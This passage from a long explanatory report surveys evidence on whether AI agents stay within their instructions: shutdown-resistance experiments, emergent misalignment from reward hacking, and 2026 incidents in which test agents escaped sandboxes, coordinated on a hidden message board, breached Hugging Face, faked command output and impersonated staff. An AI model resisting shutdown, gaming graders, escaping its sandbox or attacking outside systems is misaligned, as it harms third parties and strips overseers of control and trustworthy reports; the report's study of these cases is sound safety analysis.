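Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result, with Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rising from 93% to 97% after stricter instructions. The position of the instruction probably explains this. Schlatter and colleagues tried it both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. They found more resistance when it was in the system prompt, which is awkward for a company that wants to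 set limits there.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions explain the behaviour. The company's researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted an episode as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately request the next problem, even if it only looked around first.

| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied |
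|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the priority instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully over 500 episodes. If Gemini valued its survival for its own sake, the threat of replacement and a shutdown after the task should each have made some difference. In its written reasoning, it instead cited the unfinished problems. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply after an advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

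A reader commented on the post that the results didn't remove the original worry. He thought the model had worked out that staying on would help it finish its task, and that it complied because it gave more weight to an explicit instruction. People can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of this reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown only because it would interrupt its current task. The researcher said they were not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

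Both seem to be right. Gemini's behaviour is a weak form of what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot, and an instruction easily overrode it. This helps users who know what instruction to write and where to put it. Even then, 1,000 episodes without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

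Thorstad also points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He reads most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

### Side effects of training

Some experiments test what else a model learns when developers train it to do one thing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that has hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the models also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before the extra training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025)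 notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The comparisons matter more than the 20% figure because they show that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip such code to an unsuspecting user, and to have applied it elsewhere. The main objection is that no company would deliberately train its assistant on these examples, and that 80% of GPT-4o's answers to the chosen questions remained acceptable.

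Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is closer to ordinary practice. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where it could cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and interfere with monitoring. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

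Anthropic then trained the model further on human preferences. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises the result: this removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A company that judged such a model by its conversations would think it was well behaved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but this led to much less misconduct of other kinds, perhaps because cheating was no longer disobedient.

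In contrast, the model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways of cheating in unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. One difference is that Anthropic's experiment used preparatory documents, which may have taught its model to associate cheating with a bad character. So learning to cheat can lead to sabotage, but it doesn't always.

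Cheating is harder to dispute, and instructions often fail to stop it. Rogero reproduces a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for methods the task's designer would have intended raised it to 95%. The most effective wordings lowered it only to 70%. In the shutdown test, by contrast, a clear instruction worked.

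This may be because instruction training and reinforcement learning reward different things. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 cases in which human instructions conflicted with what an automatic grader would score highly. According to Rogero, the model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. If a developer trains a model for obedience in one stage and for results in another, the training for results may weaken the obedience.

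### Staying within the permitted scope

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives agents simulated networks to break into and tells them which systems are off limits. Every model it tested broke the rules at least sometimes to reach its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break them in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

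In July 2026 one of these exercises affected people outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

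Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the gap between the models could owe more to chance than it appears to.

AISI accepts some of the blame, because it had misconfigured some prompts so that the task seemed impossible by permitted means. The prompt named systems that were out of scope, but, as OpenAI also points out, the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed the people they contacted were real. But some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.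 AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, as the argument from instrumental subgoals predicts.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports a later test run entirely in simulation. With classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket, which sells software security, quotes OpenAI's figures for one test in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*: Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

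The results can all be correct. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, the results would have been about 29% and 6%. Astra would then be no less obedient than Sol, only better at completing attacks. That would do little to reassure someone who has to control the system, since the attacks cause the harm. The tests also differ in how clearly they state the boundary and how hard it is to succeed within it.

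OpenAI's internal tests of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later gave a less favourable result. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. A company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that leads it to shelve a product launch, but outsiders can't tell from the decision alone how often the model strayed.

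### Purpose or confusion

A model that breaks its instructions may be pursuing a goal or may just be doing the task badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at AISI, compares studies of AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers were quick to see human traits in the animals, relied on striking anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as language. The paper finds the same faults in much of the work on scheming. It recommends control conditions, clearly stated hypotheses and less language that assumes models have intentions.

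The criticism applies to the blackmail stories when people retell them without the comparison runs. It applies much less to the labelling experiment, which varied the consequence and measured the change. AISI's own incident falls between the two, because the record details what agents did but includes no comparison to show which of the several causes mattered.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities toward a goal they are given. They tested each ability separately, such as estimating the heights of blocks from noisy measurements, then calculated how well the model should do on a task that combines those abilities. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of that level, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. A system that doesn't fully pursue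 the goal in its instructions seems unlikely to relentlessly pursue a hidden one. But these were models from early 2025 working on someone else's goal. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, which trains this kind of persistence.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models' errors point in a consistent direction. It repeats each task many times and splits the error into bias, which is the average miss, and variance, which is the scatter around that average:

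incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a model should produce the number 0. If four attempts give 2, 2, 2 and 2, all the error is bias and the incoherence is 0, as it would be for a system that reliably aims at the wrong target. If they give 2, −2, 2 and −2, the average is right, so all the error is scatter and the incoherence is 1. If they give 4, 0, 4 and 0, bias and scatter contribute equally to the error and the incoherence is 0.5.

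Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across the models and tasks they measured. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but not all. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is good evidence against assuming that every failure has a plan behind it. But incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is erratic, not the total error, so a mostly erratic model can still make some consistent errors that matter a great deal. A model can also be erratic on one kind of task and consistent on another. When Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, its errors showed little scatter and were always in the direction that would protect the refusals. An erratic agent with wide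 permissions isn't under control either, although the remedy may be closer to ordinary engineering than to changing its goals.

### Whether more capable models comply better

Rogero collects conflicting results on cheating, which don't show that obedience improves steadily with capability. If it did, developers could expect the remaining failures to fade. Cursor, which makes a coding program, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models tasks they can't pass honestly, found the same general pattern, except in Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of long coding projects, found that more capable models cheat less.

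Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can finish more tasks without cheating, but it also finds more ways to cheat on the tasks it can't finish. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks started cheating on harder versions. People give better models harder work, so a drop in cheating on a fixed test may overstate the drop in actual use.

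Developers can reduce failures that they have identified. Anthropic's newer models do better on the original blackmail scenario, and in August 2026 the company reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten failures chosen as targets. That is an advance if the method is practical to repeat for each new failure. But somebody had to identify the failures first, as with moving the coin in CoinRun, so success on ten known targets is weaker evidence about a failure that nobody has thought to test.

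Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety work it "doesn't like". His worry isn't proof. OpenAI regards the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm, but it has to judge that alignment largely by tests, and a model that could underperform without being detected could also make the test results look better than they should.

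## Incidents in which models exceeded their instructions

In 2026, agents acted against real organisations in OpenAI's tests as well as AISI's. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Companies and outside researchers have also reported several smaller cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. It had switched off its cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

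According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, similar behaviour had begun in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access, which made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried and failed to get online through a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on that service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed part of this around then.

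On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the message board was. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

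Between 10 and 13 July, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed, and went on to break into the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the production machines that serve datasets, gained administrator rights over part of the infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

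Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems prompted the investigation that revealed OpenAI's connection to the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and told the public a day later.

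OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it knew about the attack. By 23 July it reported shutting down all work with the main model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Of Aguirre's five conditions for control, OpenAI met emergency shutdown fairly well but did not meet comprehensibility, because nobody there knew about the attack for more than a week.

### What the agents were trying to do

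OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

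Overall, 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, but this understates how readily they joined, because some had finished before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents' written reasoning, which METR read after the early accounts appeared, suggests that they understood that what they were doing was wrong. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were stealing answers and might not have understood that this was wrong. In late July Fortune (2026) wrote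 that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'".

METR also used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as wanting to learn about or access the program that scored their work, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. METR did not check the classifications closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

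Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope that its private data would help. METR understands that OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

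Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help others. They ended their runs early so that other agents using the board could learn something about the scorer, or tried risky experiments on the programs they were supposed to exploit. One wrote that it should "obey collective". OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to unofficial channels.

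The two reports disagree about whether agents managed to falsify records of what they had done. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made a command appear to return a false result. All were small tests, and the reasoning METR read was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI supplied METR's transcripts, so the two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to different logs.

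### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* describes cases in which testers told models they were in a simulation but left a route to the internet open. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

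In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five cases in July and August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed themselves. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later clarified that incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

In October, an independent researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI agent that looks for security weaknesses, when it left its test environment and entered an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes software for developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the agent first accessed the tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October, when WorkOS noticed an unusual number of database queries and closed off the tool. The records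 included names, telephone numbers and parts of sales conversations.

WorkOS learned the cause only because the researcher came forward. He said he had deleted the data, and WorkOS and an outside firm used his technical evidence to confirm that his agent was responsible. Other people had already used ARTEX for deliberate attacks, including on South Korean banks. A company under attack may therefore be unable to tell from the intrusion alone whether the cause is misuse or an accident.

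In the other October case, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to hack anything. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and private test records. Some posed as Epoch staff.

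andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages through it and made more than 200 attempts to reach the test records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm independently.

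### Two ways to read the cases

These incidents can be read as the result of careless testing, in which people set impossible tasks, removed safeguards and left gaps in their networks, and the software pursued the task it was given. The security specialist writing in TechRadar puts much of the blame on a mismatch between the limits stated in the instructions and those the technology enforced. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) also cautions that the WorkOS case doesn't prove that the AI had formed its own goals.

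On the other reading, all of this is true, and pursuing a task beyond its stated limits is also what one would expect of an agent. A system can do this without any wish to rebel if it gives results more weight than the limits. One of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face case a major warning shot in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

| Case | What people did | What the agents did that bears on the choice |
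|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Set unsolvable tasks, switched off filters, let the June run continue | Wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Left the internet reachable in misconfigured tests | May have believed that the targets were simulated |
| WorkOS | Left an old internal tool exposed | Left the test environment, by a route not yet public |
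| Epoch AI | Set an impossible task and forbade giving up | Returned to the live site after the move to a copy |

The first reading fits Anthropic's cases best. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is part of an exercise is mistaken about the facts, and may have respected every limit it knew of. Showing that it ignored a limit would require evidence that it continued after realising the target was real.

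The description "the software pursued the task it was given" fits the Hugging Face case less well. The agents knew that OpenAI had asked them to use a specified flaw, but they pursued a passing score by almost any means, and some gave up even that score to help other agents. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, although it also attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances.

There is also some evidence that the agents chose actions for their consequences. Hundreds switched from other projects to Hugging Face once one agent had shown a way in. Another agent dropped a planned experiment on the scorer after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. This resembles the behaviour that Kenton and colleagues' causal test is designed to detect. However, nobody deliberately varied the consequences, and the reasoning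 an agent writes down may not be what produced its decision.

OpenAI's review of training suggests that the tendency arose there. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no control for setting it. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and received a reward. Such probing outside the permitted area became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

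After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and scaffold that customers get. This supports the first reading and is good news for ordinary users, but it may be less reassuring for someone running thousands of agents that can communicate. A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and in the incident one agent found the exposed credentials and shared them with the rest.

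Both readings can be true, but they lead to different expectations. If configuration errors were the whole problem, correcting them should end it. If the agents look for whatever route leads to the result, they will look for another gap when one is closed. That happened after OpenAI rebuilt its package service and again after Trajectory Labs moved its experiment. Neither repair was complete, so these cases don't show that agents would get past a well-built barrier, but they do show that it is risky to rely on an instruction as a barrier.

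### What case reports leave out

Most of these reports don't give the number of uneventful runs, but METR's allows a rough estimate for July because it states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means between 20,000 and 90,000, the 1,200 on the message board were about 1% to 6% of the total. This rate comes from hacking tests run with the filters off, many of them unsolvable and some lasting for days, so it is weak evidence about everyday uses such as asking a chatbot to edit a letter.

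The companies also control much of the evidence. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, could not query the main model, and agreed to seven questions about a limited period. Its remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. On the online forum LessWrong, some commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that an investigation on such terms should not be called independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to fill gaps in its data.

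The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to say explicitly that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

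Some incidents also go unpublished. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

The cases above involve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and, if Trajectory Labs identified its model correctly, Google. That makes it hard to attribute the whole problem to one company's methods, but it doesn't show that the models exceed their limits equally often. The companies ran different tests, with different safeguards and an unknown number of runs, and a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

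## Usage data and surveys of researchers

Usage data show how people use agents from day to day, which incident reports rarely do. Researchers can also use these data to test Branwen's prediction that users will replace tools with agents. If he is right, the data should show people giving their systems more ways to act and checking them less.

### From reading to acting

Developers write commands that let agents do things such as search a calendar or send an email. Many publish these commands in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so that any compatible agent can use them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 published commands created between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers call these commands "tools", but each one is only part of an agent's scaffold.

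Stein used a language model to sort the commands into three kinds. Perception commands read data, reasoning commands analyse it, and action commands change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 commands and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Action commands rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Most of the rise came from commands that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to restrict than single-purpose commands, because an agent that controls a browser can do almost anything its user could do there.

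This fits the first half of the prediction, that people would give their systems more ways to act, but it is weaker evidence of replacement. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of commands that only read or analyse also grew many times over, even though their share fell.

The 65% figure also depends on how Stein counted. Developers publish commands in packages, and Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages. Each download counted as one use of every command in the package. If a package contains eight action commands and two that read data, someone who downloads it only to read data still adds eight to the action total. Downloads measure installation rather than use, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. Action commands make up only 36% of the published commands.

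Packages for software development and other IT work account for 90% of downloads. Commands for riskier work usually cover its safer parts. A medical command, for example, may process an image but not authorise a prescription. Payments are an exception, and the number of packages that can make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures don't measure autonomy, which Stein says depends on how people configure an agent, not on which commands it has. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people who deploy agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

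### How closely people supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more direct evidence about supervision. It measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

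The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests it depended partly on what users were willing to allow, and not only on what the models could do.

Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks that needed more correction.

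Karnofsky expected something like this when he allowed people to drop review steps that experience had shown to be unnecessary. But experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Even after 750 sessions without a serious failure, the true rate could still be about one in 250.

In later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to run a particular command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are routine, but people seem to pay more attention to decisions they often want to change.

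In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. Another program now reviews each of the agent's commands, and the agent asks the user only in some of the cases where that program blocks one. Users and administrators can still choose a different setting.

People have kept more control over what the agent is trying to do than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each message from a person set off about ten actions by the agent.

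This change is more limited than Branwen's prediction suggests. Users have largely handed over the individual steps, where human review takes the most time, but still choose most of the aims. However, the analysis excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so it omits the agents that best fit his prediction.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, including agents the customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). A Claude model classified the actions and tended to overreport human involvement, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. The figures cover only Anthropic's models, and the company has a commercial interest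 in showing that people can safely give its agents more autonomy.

### Adoption by companies

Company surveys cover agents from every developer, though in much less detail. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their firm was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller firms stayed at 22%.

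McKinsey defined an agent as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. The definition is based on capability, so it would include a system whose users approve every step. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their firms were "scaling" agents.

Agents haven't displaced chatbots in these firms. About 47% of all respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the business, more than twice the share for agents. Agent use is also low within individual business functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 12% of respondents reported agents at scale in IT, the leading function, and 3% in manufacturing. Thirty-seven percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

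### The case for normal technology

The main alternative to Branwen's prediction is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI.

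Their argument depends on separating new methods from useful products, and products from widespread use. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but an organisation has to find out whether a product works in its own conditions, and mistakes slow this down. Their example is a program sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That helps identify sepsis in old records, but by the time a doctor has prescribed them, a warning is too late to be useful.

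Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the "capability-reliability gap" and describe it as a major barrier to useful agents. Even small error rates make long tasks hard. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. In February 2026 their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, announced a paper on measuring the gap.

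*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also finds that unreliability makes organisations less willing to deploy agents. It says that agents invent answers, lose track of long tasks and are sensitive to small changes in wording. Software is an exception, because programs can test the output and errors appear quickly. In law, a qualified person has to check the work.

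Much of the usage data fits this account. Most activity is in software, where work is easy to check. Most runs are short, people still do most of the planning, and firms report little new profit. The smooth rise in the length of the longest runs also suggests that people are deciding how much autonomy to grant.

The speed of the change fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. The share of large firms scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, and action commands went from about a quarter of downloads to nearly two-thirds in 16 months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that published commands are products, and that trying a product is not the same as reorganising a business around it. They predict that the economic effects will take decades, and two years of data cannot settle that.

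Often an individual user or the vendor, rather than the organisation, chooses how much autonomy to grant. Gusto, a payroll software company and one of Anthropic's customers, adopted the automatic check because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards switching them off entirely. Staff may stop following even a careful company policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so slow adoption gives people time to adapt. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on slow adoption, which would not have prevented it. The attack began in a developer's own test and mostly involved a model that no customer had adopted.

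The blogger oliviahelens objects more generally, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is logically correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason for their view. They consider "superintelligent" AI incoherent as people usually describe it. Adoption rates can't support that claim, because they concern systems that already exist.

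### Why usage does not reveal goals

Suppose two coding models produce equally good work on ordinary tasks, but one has learned reliable programming habits while the other does whatever will make the tests pass. Users would download them equally often, approve the same share of their commands and let them run for just as long. The models would behave differently only when cheating became the easier way to pass.

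Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two models by observing ordinary use, just as they could not distinguish the two goals by observing the CoinRun training levels. They would have to vary the consequences of the models' choices, as in Kenton and colleagues' causal test. Usage data record only what people allow a system to do, which affects how much harm it could cause.

### What researchers believe

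According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, finds that failures by agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. It adds that interactions between agents create further risks. The reduced opportunity to intervene is a concern whether an agent makes a simple mistake or pursues a goal of its own.

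Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed experts about the dispute over whether to treat AI as a tool or an agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The 111 respondents, who all had training or experience in machine learning, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were based on common objections in earlier interviews with AI researchers. The last three columns below give each group's average rating.

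| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
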